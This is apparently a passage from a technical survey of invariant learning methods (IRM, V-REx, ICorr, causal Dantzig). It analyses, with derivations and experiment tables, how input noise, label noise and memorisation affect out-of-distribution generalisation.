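In a test on a US health survey, Konti and colleagues gave each of three groups a different set of features so that the estimated lowest losses differed clearly (0.32, 0.25 and 0.29). Their method's largest excess loss was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for four alternatives. The method also aligns the groups' internal representations, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline. Separate experiments indicated that the baseline helps when the lowest losses differ and the estimates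 of them are reliable.

The result was the opposite on data from four heart clinics with separate feature sets, where the largest excess loss was 0.219, against 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. At the Swiss clinic, which had only 123 patients, the safety margin lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, removing most of the correction for noise. Konti and colleagues consider such unreliable estimates a likely reason for the poor result, along with the alignment of the representations.

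## Input noise that differs between environments

IRM tolerates target noise because it leaves the average of $Y$ at each input unchanged, but noise in the inputs changes that average. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) illustrates that such noise is common in medicine. Researchers often average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy clinic takes one with whatever device is available. In photographs, the noise may come from a cheap sensor or from snow on an animal's coat.

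### How noise flattens a slope

Let $Z$ be a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y=Z+\varepsilon$. The model doesn't observe $Z$ but a reading $X=Z+\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ is independent of everything else and has variance $\sigma^2$. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac1{1+\sigma^2}$$

This is 1 without noise and 0.5 when $\sigma^2=1$. Statisticians call the effect attenuation or regression dilution. A very high reading is usually high partly because of noise, so the best prediction is closer to the average than the reading is.

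If the signal and the noise are Gaussian, the average of $Y$ given $X=h$ is $h$ in an environment without noise and $h/2$ in one with $\sigma^2=1$. The relation between $Y$ and $Z$ is the same in both, but $X$ fails IRM's original condition. The practical version also rejects it. For the predictor $bX$, the zero-gradient condition is $b^2(1+\sigma^2)=b$, and the only solution that the two environments share is $b=0$. V-REx fares no better, because the risk is

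$$(1-b)^2+b^2\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

and this is equal in both environments only if $b=0$. With an unlimited penalty, both methods therefore predict zero for every input. IRM's advantage over V-REx under unequal target noise does not extend to input noise.

Even when input noise is constant, the best slope on $X$ changes between environments if the variance of the signal $Z$ changes. When $Z$ has variance $s$, the best slope is $s/(s+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2=1$ everywhere, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as $s$ goes from 1 to 4. A pure covariate shift in $Z$ is therefore also a concept shift for a model that uses only $X$.

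Luijken and colleagues simulated how a change in input noise affects a clinical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with one input on 2,000 patients and applied it to 2,000 new patients whose input had more, less or the same amount of noise. The calibration slope in the table is the number by which the model's scores in the new data should be multiplied to get the right level of confidence. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious.

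| Readings in the new data | AUC, original data | AUC, new data | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Equally noisy | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

Input noise doesn't harm calibration if it is equal across environments, however large it is. Readings more precise than those used in training improve the ranking of patients but leave the model far too cautious. Apart from an intercept, the calibration slope is the best value of IRMv1's dummy scale $w$, so IRMv1 in effect requires a calibration slope of 1 in every training environment. A model with a single slope on the same input cannot meet this requirement in all environments if their input noise differs.

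### The two-bit example with noise

Jin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the two-bit version of Colored MNIST from section 4, in which the shape bit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. They draw one noise value per example and add it to both bits. The noise has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in the first environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the second. They report that IRMv1 and V-REx with unlimited penalties then predict zero and have a loss of 0.50 in every environment, while their method, ICorr, has a loss of 0.18.

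The result for ICorr is correct, but the other two need a correction. A predictor based on shape alone does fail both conditions, for the reason just given. Predictors that use both bits can still satisfy them. Let $n$ be the average squared disturbance, which is 0.05 in the first environment and 0.03 in the second. The IRMv1 condition for $f=uS+vC$ becomes

$$u^2+v^2+1.6\,b_e\,uv+n(u+v)^2=0.8u+b_e\,v$$

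with $b_e=0.6$ and $0.5$ as before. Each environment gives an ellipse through the origin, and the two ellipses cross there at an angle. Two closed curves that cross once must cross again, so zero cannot be the only solution. For V-REx, equal risk is a single equation in two unknowns, which gives a whole curve of solutions. The next table shows the solutions with the lowest training loss. As in the paper, the losses are for inputs without noise.

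| Method, unlimited penalty | u (shape) | v (colour) | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no penalty) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| V-REx | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| ICorr | 0.77 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The rows for ERM and ICorr agree with the published losses. In the simulations by Jin and colleagues, IRMv1 relied more and more on colour as the penalty grew, which fits the table. It then jumped to zero at a penalty strength of about $2^{25}$, probably because of limited numerical precision, since the solution in the table also has zero penalty and a much lower loss.

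For IRMv1, this solution is worse than a collapse. Colour has the larger weight, so the prediction takes the sign of colour whenever the two bits disagree, which gives an error rate of 90% in the test environment. A third environment with unrelated noise would usually rule it out and leave only the zero solution.

V-REx, by contrast, keeps colour because it offsets the extra input noise in the first environment. That noise raises the risk of a shape-based predictor there. Colour is more reliable in that environment, so giving it some weight lowers the risk and closes the gap with the second environment. If we swap the two noise levels, V-REx gives colour a small negative weight instead. Whether input noise pushes V-REx towards a spurious feature therefore depends on which environment is noisier.

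### Equal covariance

ICorr, short for invariant correlation, replaces the variance of the risks with the variance of another quantity:

$$\min_f\ \sum_eR_e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_m),\qquad \rho_e=\mathbb E_e\big[(f(X)-\mathbb E_e[f(X)])\,Y\big]$$

The quantity $\rho_e$, which Jin and colleagues call a correlation, is the covariance of prediction and target, because they do not divide by the standard deviations. Independent noise increases the variance of the predictions without changing their covariance with $Y$, so a penalty on the actual correlation would be sensitive to the noise. In the scalar example with $\varepsilon=0$, noise of variance 1 reduces the correlation of $X$ and $Y$ from 1 to 0.71, while the covariance stays at 1.

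In the two-bit example, $\rho_e=0.8u+b_ev$, which does not contain the noise. Since $b_e$ differs between environments, the covariances are equal only if $v=0$. Requiring equal covariances is almost the same as Huh and Baidya's condition from section 4, which equalises the average prediction for a given label. ICorr subtracts the mean prediction, which makes it insensitive to noise that shifts all the inputs of an environment in one direction, as the noise does here.

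Jin and colleagues prove a more general statement. They assume $Y=\gamma\cdot Z+\varepsilon$, where $Z$ now contains several invariant features. Each environment adds its own independent noise $\eta_e$ to $Z$. The model receives a mixture of these noisy features and the spurious ones, and some map can recover $Z+\eta_e$ from the mixture. The predictor that they regard as the goal is $f=\gamma\cdot(Z+\eta_e)$, which applies the noise-free coefficients to the noisy features. Their theorem is that

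$$\rho_e=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\cdot Z+\gamma\cdot\eta_e,\ \gamma\cdot Z+\varepsilon)=\mathrm{Var}(\gamma\cdot Z)$$

in every environment, so the ICorr penalty is zero. The proof is this one line, since $\eta_e$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent of $Z$ and of each other.

Two corollaries show that IRMv1 and V-REx both penalise the predictor that ICorr accepts when the loss is half the squared error and the noise has mean zero. For this predictor, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises equals $\mathrm{Var}(\gamma\cdot\eta_e)$, which is positive wherever there is noise. The risk, whose variance between environments V-REx penalises, equals $\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\gamma\cdot\eta_e)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$, which differs between environments if the noise does.

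However, ICorr does not necessarily return that predictor. In the scalar example, $\rho_e=b$ in both environments, so the penalty is zero for every slope and ICorr minimises only the average risk. This gives the ERM slope of $\tfrac23$ rather than 1. ICorr can remove a feature whose covariance with the target varies, but ordinary risk minimisation sets the scale of the remaining features.

### What equal covariance misses

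Equal covariance is a necessary condition for the predictor in the theorem, but it isn't sufficient. The chain from section 6, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows how it can fail. The covariance there is

$$\rho_e=(b_1+b_2)\,\sigma_1^2+b_2\,\sigma_Y^2$$

If only the target noise $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, $b_2$ must be zero, and ICorr finds the causal model that V-REx missed. But the formula does not include the noise in $X_2$, so if only that noise differs between environments, every predictor satisfies the condition and ICorr gives the same answer as ERM. With variances of 1 and 4 for the noise in $X_2$, and 1 for everything else, ICorr puts a weight of 0.29 on $X_2$. If the variance of that noise later rises to 100, the risk is 8.7, compared with 1 for the causal model. IRMv1 and V-REx both find the causal model in this case because their penalties detect the changing noise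 that makes $X_2$ unreliable.

Covariate shift is a more serious problem. The theorem requires $\mathrm{Var}(\gamma\cdot Z)$ to be the same in every environment, which Jin and colleagues assume in their proof without justification. Suppose that in the chain only $\sigma_1^2$ changes, from 1 to 4. Equal covariance then requires $b_1+b_2=0$, and the best such predictor is $\tfrac12(X_2-X_1)$, with risks of 1.5 and 4.5. ERM, IRM and V-REx all give $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$, with a risk of 0.5 in both environments. In Example 1 of the IRM paper, ICorr with an unlimited penalty predicts zero.

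Classification has the same difficulty. Suppose the shape bit is $+1$ in half the images of one environment and 90% of the images in another, and shape mispredicts the label 10% of the time in both. Its covariance with the label is then 0.8 in the first environment and 0.29 in the second. ICorr would penalise shape because the classes are unbalanced in the second environment.

An older method has the opposite strengths. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, look for coefficients $\beta$ such that

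$$\mathbb E_e\big[X_k\,(Y-\beta\cdot X)\big]$$

is the same in every environment for each input $X_k$. The causal coefficients have this property in a linear system if the environments differ only by independent additions to the inputs, even when hidden variables affect both the inputs and $Y$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that measurement noise in the inputs does not disturb it, provided the noise has the same distribution everywhere. The noise in $Y$ may differ. With one input, the solution is the change in $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ between two environments divided by the change in $\mathrm{Var}(X)$.

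The next table gives the slope on $X$ that each method selects in the scalar example. Methods with a penalty apply it with unlimited weight. The noise-free slope is 1.

| What differs between the two environments | IRM | V-REx | ICorr | Causal Dantzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance: 0 and 1 (signal variance 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Signal variance: 1 and 4 (noise variance 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

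ICorr needs a constant signal, while causal Dantzig and V-REx need constant noise. If both the signal and the noise vary, a slope of 1 violates all four conditions. Before choosing a penalty, a user who suspects noisy inputs therefore has to know whether the signal or the noise is constant, and the training risks alone are not enough to determine this.

### Experiments with ICorr

Jin and colleagues tested ICorr on Colored MNIST with the network and settings of the earlier IRM and V-REx experiments, changing only the penalty. The first training environment had no noise. The second had either no noise or Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 or 1. They trained each method 100 times per noise setting. The table shows mean accuracy in percent on test images without noise. Fishr equalises the variance of the gradients across environments.

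| Method | No noise | Variance 0.5 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| V-REx | 69.0 | 43.2 | 33.0 |
| Fishr | 69.1 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| ICorr | 68.3 | 53.7 | 44.2 |

Without noise, the four invariance methods perform almost equally well. With noise, ICorr is clearly the best, but its mean accuracy of 53.7% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and at the highest noise level it does worse than guessing. At the middle noise level, individual ICorr runs ranged from 26.7% to 69.4%, while the best V-REx run reached 58.7%. When the test images also had noise of variance 0.5, ICorr averaged 57.2% and V-REx 42.0%.

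The averages include only runs whose test accuracy was below their training accuracy, the same filter against degenerate rules as in section 5. This filter requires test labels and may remove more runs from one method than from another. The settings came from experiments without noise, so the comparison doesn't show how well IRMv1 or V-REx would do if tuned for noisy data.

It also matters which environment has the noise. Here it is the second, where colour is wrong only 10% of the time. As in the two-bit example, colour is more reliable in the noisier environment, so equalising risk favours colour. Noise in the first environment might have hurt V-REx less.

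The size of the noise may not fully explain the results. With uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 added in the second training environment and at test, V-REx averaged 45.4% accuracy and ICorr 53.6% over 20 runs each. These accuracies are similar to those with Gaussian noise at the middle level, although the uniform noise has less than 1% of the variance. Perhaps the network learned to recognise the noisy environment. Most of the background in a digit image is constant, so even faint noise is detectable there. A network that can tell the environments apart can apply a different rule in each, which is the loophole described in section 2 for day and night pictures.

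On photographs the differences are smaller. Jin and colleagues added Gaussian noise, stronger in some environments than in others, to PACS and to VLCS, which combines photographs from four image collections. They used DomainBed, a standard test framework, with its default settings. Averaged over the four choices of test environment, the accuracies were:

| Method | Noisy PACS | Noisy VLCS |
|---|---|---|
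| ERM | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| IRMv1 | 85.7 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| V-REx | 87.8 | 78.4 |
| Fishr | 87.7 | 77.9 |
| ICorr | 89.5 | 80.4 |

ICorr was best or tied for best in seven of the eight individual tests. During training, however, Jin and colleagues used accuracy on held-out data from the test environment to choose which saved version of each network to evaluate. A lead of about two points could depend on that choice, and they report no margins of error.

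ICorr was also tested on the waterbird pictures from section 3 and a collection of celebrity portraits, where it beat ERM and group DRO by 0.6 to 1.3 points. In these tests the strength of the training noise depended on the class, for example 0.2 for waterbirds and 0.4 for landbirds. The noise level then helps to predict the label, which violates the theorem's assumption of independent noise. The scores are also averages over all test pictures, although group DRO is designed to improve results for the worst group.

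### When the test inputs are noisy too

The theorem treats the noise-free coefficients as the goal, but they are not always the best ones to use. In the scalar example with $\varepsilon=0$, the mean squared errors are:

| Slope on X | No noise | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (noise-free) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.67 (ERM and ICorr) | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
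| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best for that environment | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When the noise variance exceeds 1, the noise-free slope does worse than ignoring the input. The right slope depends on how noisy the readings will be in use, which is why statisticians disagree about whether to correct for measurement error. *MEBoost* (2017), a paper on choosing variables from noisy measurements, cites Buonaccorsi's argument against correction, which is that future predictions will also rely on noisy readings, so we want the attenuated slope. This is provably right for a simple regression with a large sample if the noise stays the same. But in *MEBoost*'s experiments, correction reduced prediction error even on noisy readings.

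The noise-free slope is clearly the right one to use in two cases. One is when future readings will be precise. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) gives the example of a study that uses cheap measurements although doctors will later have the true values, and describes the task as predicting across domains. The other is when somebody will intervene on the signal. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that attenuation can be ignored when predicting from noisy readings, but that the attenuated slope understates the effect on $Y$ of changing the signal itself.

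Between these cases, the target is the average of $Y$ given the noisy reading. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, point out that this average depends on the distribution of $Z$, as the formula $s/(s+\sigma^2)$ shows, as well as on the relation between $Y$ and $Z$ and the distribution of the noise. These cannot always be estimated from the data. For example, in a linear model with Gaussian noise, if the variances of both the target noise and the input noise are unknown, the slope is not identifiable, which means that different slopes fit the data equally well. Jiang and Ma suggest measuring each input twice. The difference between two readings of the same signal has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the noise variance can be estimated from the repeated readings.

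Once we know the noise level, we can use standard corrections. *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution* (2018) describes one called simulation-extrapolation, which adds noise to the inputs in steps, records how the coefficients change, and extrapolates the trend back to zero noise. A cruder use of the same idea would help IRM and V-REx. If we add noise of variance 1 to the clean environment in the scalar example, the best slope is 0.5 and the risks are equal in both environments, so neither penalty counts against using $X$. However, we lose the clean environment's precise readings.

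Another option is to adapt the predictor to each new environment instead of using a single fixed one. *Context is Environment* (2023) proposes a model, ICRM, that receives other examples from the same environment along with the input. It argues that a relation which varies over the original inputs can become invariant once the context is part of the input. In the scalar example, for instance, if the signal has variance 1 in every environment, the best prediction is always $X/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and unlabelled readings are enough to estimate $\mathrm{Var}(X)$. With noise of variance 4, this gives a slope of 0.2 and the lowest possible error for that environment, 0.80. No fixed slope achieves the lowest possible error in all three environments of the table.

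*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) compares this kind of adaptation with a more restricted one. A contextual predictor, which receives a summary of the environment, can continuously reduce an input's weight as the input becomes noisier. The restricted method only chooses which inputs to use, or averages fixed predictors, so it cannot follow such a change exactly, but it has fewer quantities to estimate from a handful of training environments. According to the paper, it should do better when many inputs need no adaptation or when the new environment differs in ways that the training environments did not cover.

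Adaptation from unlabelled inputs again depends on knowing what has changed. If the new readings have a variance of 5, the signal variance may be 1 and the noise variance 4, in which case the right slope is 0.2. Or the signal may have variance 5 with no noise, in which case the right slope is 1. Taking a second reading for some of the new cases would distinguish the two without any new labels.

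## Label noise and memorisation in large networks

Suppose that annotators mislabel a share $\eta$ of the training examples in every environment, regardless of the input. In principle, both IRM and V-REx can handle this noise, because the irreducible error and the probability of each label given the invariant feature are the same in every environment. With unlimited data, ERM can too. Qiao and Low show that with two classes and $\eta$ below one half, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives the true class a probability of $1-\eta$, so it still predicts the correct class. Problems arise when the sample is finite and the network is large enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones.

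### The cost of memorising exceptions

Qiao and Low analyse a linear classifier whose input has three parts. The invariant features determine the true label. The spurious features agree with it in a fraction $\gamma$ of the training examples. The nuisance features are random numbers unrelated to the label, but they outnumber the examples, so the classifier can use them to identify any single example and give it any label.

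Two classifiers can then fit all $n$ training labels. One uses the invariant features and memorises the $n\eta$ flipped examples. The other uses the spurious features and memorises every example whose recorded label disagrees with them, which makes $n[\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)]$ in total. For 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, the numbers are:

| Flip rate | Memorised by the invariant classifier | Memorised by the spurious classifier | Difference |
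|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

The invariant classifier always has less to memorise, but its advantage, $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$, shrinks as the noise grows.

Memorising also makes the weights larger. In a high-dimensional space the fingerprints of different examples are almost perpendicular, so each memorised example adds roughly the same amount $C$ to the squared length (norm) of the weight vector. Let $w_{\text{inv}}$ be the first classifier's weights on the invariant features and $w_{\text{spu}}$ the second's weights on the spurious ones. The theorem states that, with high probability, the spurious classifier has the smaller total norm if

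$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side measures how much harder the invariant feature is to learn than the spurious one. Qiao and Low assume this is positive because the shape of a cow is harder to learn than the colour of grass. The right side measures how hard it is to memorise the additional exceptions. A stronger spurious correlation or more label noise makes the condition easier to meet, and more data makes it harder.

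The norm matters because, when a linear classifier can fit all the training labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the solution with the smallest norm for a given margin. If the spurious classifier has a smaller norm than the invariant one, training will not end at the invariant one, but it need not end at the spurious one either. Qiao and Low note that a classifier using both kinds of feature has a smaller norm still, so the theorem rules out full invariance without determining how much weight the spurious feature receives.

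They checked this in a simulation with 1,000 examples, $\gamma=0.99$, five invariant features, five spurious ones and 3,000 nuisance features. Only ten training examples contradicted the spurious correlation. Without label noise, logistic regression still classified such minority examples almost perfectly at test time. As the noise increased, the error rate rose much faster on these examples than on the majority, and the decision boundary tilted towards the spurious features. More data reduced both error rates.

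The spurious classifier had the larger norm without noise but tended to have the smaller one as noise increased, as the theorem suggests. However, the two kinds of feature had the same dimension and variance in this simulation, so the design didn't make either harder to learn. The theorem assumes a difference in difficulty and doesn't explain how one arises here.

### How the penalties resist memorisation

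ERM rewards a network for memorising a wrong label, since this lowers the training loss. IRMv1 can reverse the reward. Let $\phi$ be the network's score for an example, with a probability of $\sigma(\phi)=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ for label 1. Qiao and Low show that for a single example with label $y$, the IRMv1 gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$\alpha(\phi)=1+2\lambda\phi\,\big[\sigma(\phi)+\phi\,\sigma(\phi)(1-\sigma(\phi))-y\big]$$

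where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. For $y=1$ this simplifies to

$$\alpha(\phi)=1-2\lambda\,\phi\,(1-\sigma(\phi))\,(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi))$$

With a large $\lambda$, the factor becomes negative at $\phi\approx1/\lambda$ and positive again at $\phi\approx1.28$, where $\phi\,\sigma(\phi)=1$. These are its values for $\lambda=100$:

| Score φ | Probability of the recorded label | Factor α |
|---|---|---|
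| −1 | 27% | 187 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −25 |
| 1 | 73% | −13 |
| 2 | 88% | 37 |
| 4 | 98% | 43 |

The penalty is zero when the network gives the recorded label a probability of 50% or 100%, and it peaks in between, at about 78%. A low probability rises quickly towards 50%. Between 50% and about 78%, the gradient changes sign and pushes the probability back down, so the loss on the example oscillates. Above 78%, the penalty speeds up fitting. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can move the probability past the peak, and that an isolated wrong label cannot.

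The single-example formula leaves out that IRMv1 squares an average over the whole environment. If $g_e$ is the average derivative of the loss with respect to the dummy scale, the factor for an example with label 1 becomes

$$1+2\lambda\,g_e\,\big(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi)\big)$$

$g_e$ is negative when greater confidence would lower the training loss, which is always the case once the network classifies every training example correctly. A strong penalty then reverses the gradient only for examples whose recorded label has a probability below 78%. Examples with flipped labels tend to be in this group, so the averaged version supports the explanation. In this version, the resistance also fades as $g_e$ approaches zero.

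V-REx works through the negative weights described in section 3, which push an environment's risk back up when it has fallen well below the average. Memorising an example lowers the risk only in that example's environment. Qiao and Low therefore expect the negative weight to make the network unlearn the example but keep features that lower the risk in every environment. The penalty has little effect if the network memorises at the same pace in every environment, because the variance between the risks then stays small.

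Group DRO has no negative weights. Memorising a wrong label in the worst environment lowers its objective, as it does for ERM. Group DRO concentrates on whichever environment is worst, which slows memorisation for a while but doesn't stop it.

### Colored MNIST as the noise rises

To test these predictions, Qiao and Low trained small networks on Colored MNIST for 5,000 steps, varying the rate of label flips in the training environments. They flipped the labels after colouring the images. At a flip rate of 25%, shape therefore agrees with 75% of the recorded labels and colour with 67.5%, so a method that learned only general rules would still prefer shape.

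The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of training examples with flipped labels for which the network reproduced the wrong label. Mixup is a form of data augmentation that blends two images and their labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 15% | 25% | Wrong labels reproduced at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 77.8 | 63.1 | 39.5 | 74.5 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 24.7 | 77.7 |
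| Group DRO | 97.3 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| IRM | 96.8 | 86.5 | 76.6 | 73.2 | 26.8 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 57.8 | 41.2 |

Without noise, ERM does as well as the other methods, even though colour correctly predicts the label 85% of the time in training. With 25% noise, ERM falls below chance and IRM leads it by 34 points. IRM's lead over V-REx is less certain, because its standard error is 9 points. Robustness to noise depends on the penalty and doesn't extend to all domain generalisation methods. At the highest noise level, Fishr reached 67.6%, while Fish, which aligns the gradients of different environments, reached only 37.7%.

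The last column measures more than memorisation. A network that only followed colour would reproduce about 15% of the wrong labels, since colour disagrees with the true label that often. Part of the strong correlation that Qiao and Low found between memorisation and test error probably arises because reliance on colour affects both.

When training was extended to 20,000 steps with 25% noise, ERM, Mixup and group DRO memorised the wrong labels, so group DRO's earlier advantage was temporary. IRM and V-REx with strong penalties did not memorise them severely, although a network that had memorised every training label would have had zero penalty.

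### Real data

The advantage disappears on photographs and text. Qiao and Low built Waterbirds+ by dividing the waterbird pictures of section 3 into two environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other. They built CelebA+ the same way from portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for these two datasets. The other four consist of images from distinct sources, and for them the table shows average accuracy on a source left out of training.

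| Dataset and flip rate | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+, none | 81.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| Waterbirds+, 10% | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Waterbirds+, 25% | 50.4 | 47.8 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| CelebA+, 10% | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 61.7 | 64.6 |
| CelebA+, 25% | 55.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| PACS, 25% | 74.5 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
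| VLCS, 25% | 71.9 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| OfficeHome, 25% | 54.9 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| TerraIncognita, 25% | 48.5 | 44.4 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 51.3 |

IRM, the best method on noisy Colored MNIST, scores below ERM in every row. V-REx leads ERM by 4.5 points on CelebA+ at 10% noise and trails it by 5 at 25%. Mixup, the worst method on noisy Colored MNIST, is best or tied for best on all four image collections. On PACS, most of IRM's deficit comes from one test environment, the sketches, where it reaches 56.4% and ERM reaches 69.3%. On the photographs, IRM is 2.6 points ahead of ERM.

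We can't learn much from some of these comparisons. At 25% noise, every method's worst-group accuracy on the two-class datasets is near the 50% expected from guessing. Qiao and Low also selected models using data from the test distribution and tried only 20 settings per method, which they say may be too few to find each method's best result.

They offer several explanations for the missing advantage. One is that they started from networks already trained on a large image collection, which performed well after few steps, and that they stopped training early on the bird and portrait data. Both leave less time for memorisation. On Waterbirds+ with 25% noise, ERM reproduced 35.1% of the wrong labels, compared with 74.5% on Colored MNIST. But IRM reproduced 38.7% and V-REx 37.8%, so the penalties did not reduce memorisation on this dataset.

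The spurious feature also may not be the easier one to learn. For example, gender may be harder to recognise in a portrait than blond hair, and then the theorem's condition fails.

The environments may also be too similar. In Colored MNIST, the spurious correlation differs by ten percentage points between the training environments. Qiao and Low put the difference in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ below two points, although the published group sizes imply about 3.2 for Waterbirds+ and 0.6 for CelebA+. Both sets of figures are much smaller than in Colored MNIST, so the penalties are based on much less variation. When the environments come from entirely different sources, such as paintings and sketches, each may have its own spurious features. Qiao and Low suspect that learning all of these is harder than learning the invariant features, so ERM may find the invariant features without a penalty.

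### When the penalties vanish

An experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* seems to contradict the idea that IRM and V-REx resist memorisation. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM alone and recorded both penalties without including them in the training objective. Given enough time, the network fitted its training images almost perfectly and both penalties fell towards zero. Nothing in this process stops the network from predicting from colour and memorising the exceptions, which doesn't help it on new images.

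Suppose that after memorisation the training risks are 0.001 and 0.002. With a penalty strength of 100, V-REx gives the two environments weights of 0.95 and 1.05, which are close to ERM's equal weights. The IRMv1 penalty is also small, since $g_e$ is close to zero.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Perfect memorisation satisfies both penalties, so neither can move a network away from it once the network has memorised the data. A strong penalty can still prevent the network from reaching that point, which is presumably what happened in the 20,000-step runs. The resistance therefore depends on the path that training takes, and the minimum of the objective doesn't guarantee it.

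Using a strong penalty from the start does not solve the problem, as explained in section 3. In the single-example formula with $\lambda=100$, the penalty pushes every score between about 0.01 and 1.26 back towards zero. Krueger and colleagues suggest two stages, in which the network first learns whatever features are predictive and the penalty then selects the stable ones.

Their training curves show why there is time for this. Within a few passes through the data, training accuracy reached 85% and test accuracy 15%, as expected from a network that relies on colour. Accuracy on the images in greyscale kept improving, so the network was still learning about shape even though colour determined its predictions. A penalty introduced at this point can therefore select shape as a useful feature.

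The period ends when held-out accuracy begins to fall behind training accuracy, the signal from section 3. This gap is easy to detect here because colour, the best general rule, is right only 85% of the time, so any training accuracy above 85% comes from memorisation.

Avoiding memorisation matters even when all the labels are correct. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study linear classifiers with two training environments and many more input dimensions than examples. They prove that in some such problems, any method that separates the training data with a positive margin will, with 99% probability, produce a classifier with an error rate of at least 50% in the worst environment. An invariant classifier that separates the data exists, but with so many dimensions, no method can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that separate the data.

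In a simulation by Wald and colleagues, IRMv1 and V-REx improved on ERM when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, both methods fitted the training data perfectly and their worst-case accuracy approached ERM's. The penalties did not prevent this perfect fit, so their success on Colored MNIST doesn't carry over to every large model. Wald and colleagues also prove that IRMv1 favours large margins when the data are separable, which agrees with the positive factor at high scores.

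The remedy is to apply the penalty to data that the model has not fitted. The first stage trains one classifier per environment on half of the examples. The second stage uses the other half to choose the two weights that combine these classifiers, subject to an invariance condition. Two weights are too few to memorise the examples, so differences between the environments remain visible. With the V-REx penalty in the second stage, this method learned robust predictors even in high dimensions.

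*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also reports that IRMv1 tends to overfit. It extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty across environments to simulate a more varied training set. Extrapolation increases the differences between the environments' penalties, so it should help most while those penalties are still well above zero.

### Telling wrong labels from rare examples

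We could try to find and correct wrong labels instead of relying on a penalty to resist them. Most methods for this treat a high loss as a sign of an error. With several environments this is risky because a correctly labelled cow on a beach also has a high loss. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) report in *Noise-Aware Generalization* that an existing method took most of its supposedly clean examples from one of the four image collections in VLCS and treated most of another collection as noise.

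The DL4ND method treats examples with a low loss early in training as correctly labelled and averages their features for each class in each environment. It then gives every high-loss example the class of the closest average from a different environment. Within one environment, a wrong label can look right because of a shared colour or background, and comparing across environments makes such coincidences less likely.

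On rotated MNIST digits with 30% of the labels switched between similar-looking digits, DL4ND raised the share of correct labels from about 76% to 98%. Accuracy on new rotations was 97.8%, against 87.9% for a baseline that compared examples within each environment. On OfficeHome with 60% of labels flipped at random, adding DL4ND to three existing methods raised their accuracy on new environments by 9 to 12 points. The gains were less consistent on wildlife photographs with 20% noise, where one method improved by 3.1 points and another lost 1.8. DL4ND depends on spurious features differing between environments, so it would probably not help much in Colored MNIST, where each colour goes with the same label in both training environments.

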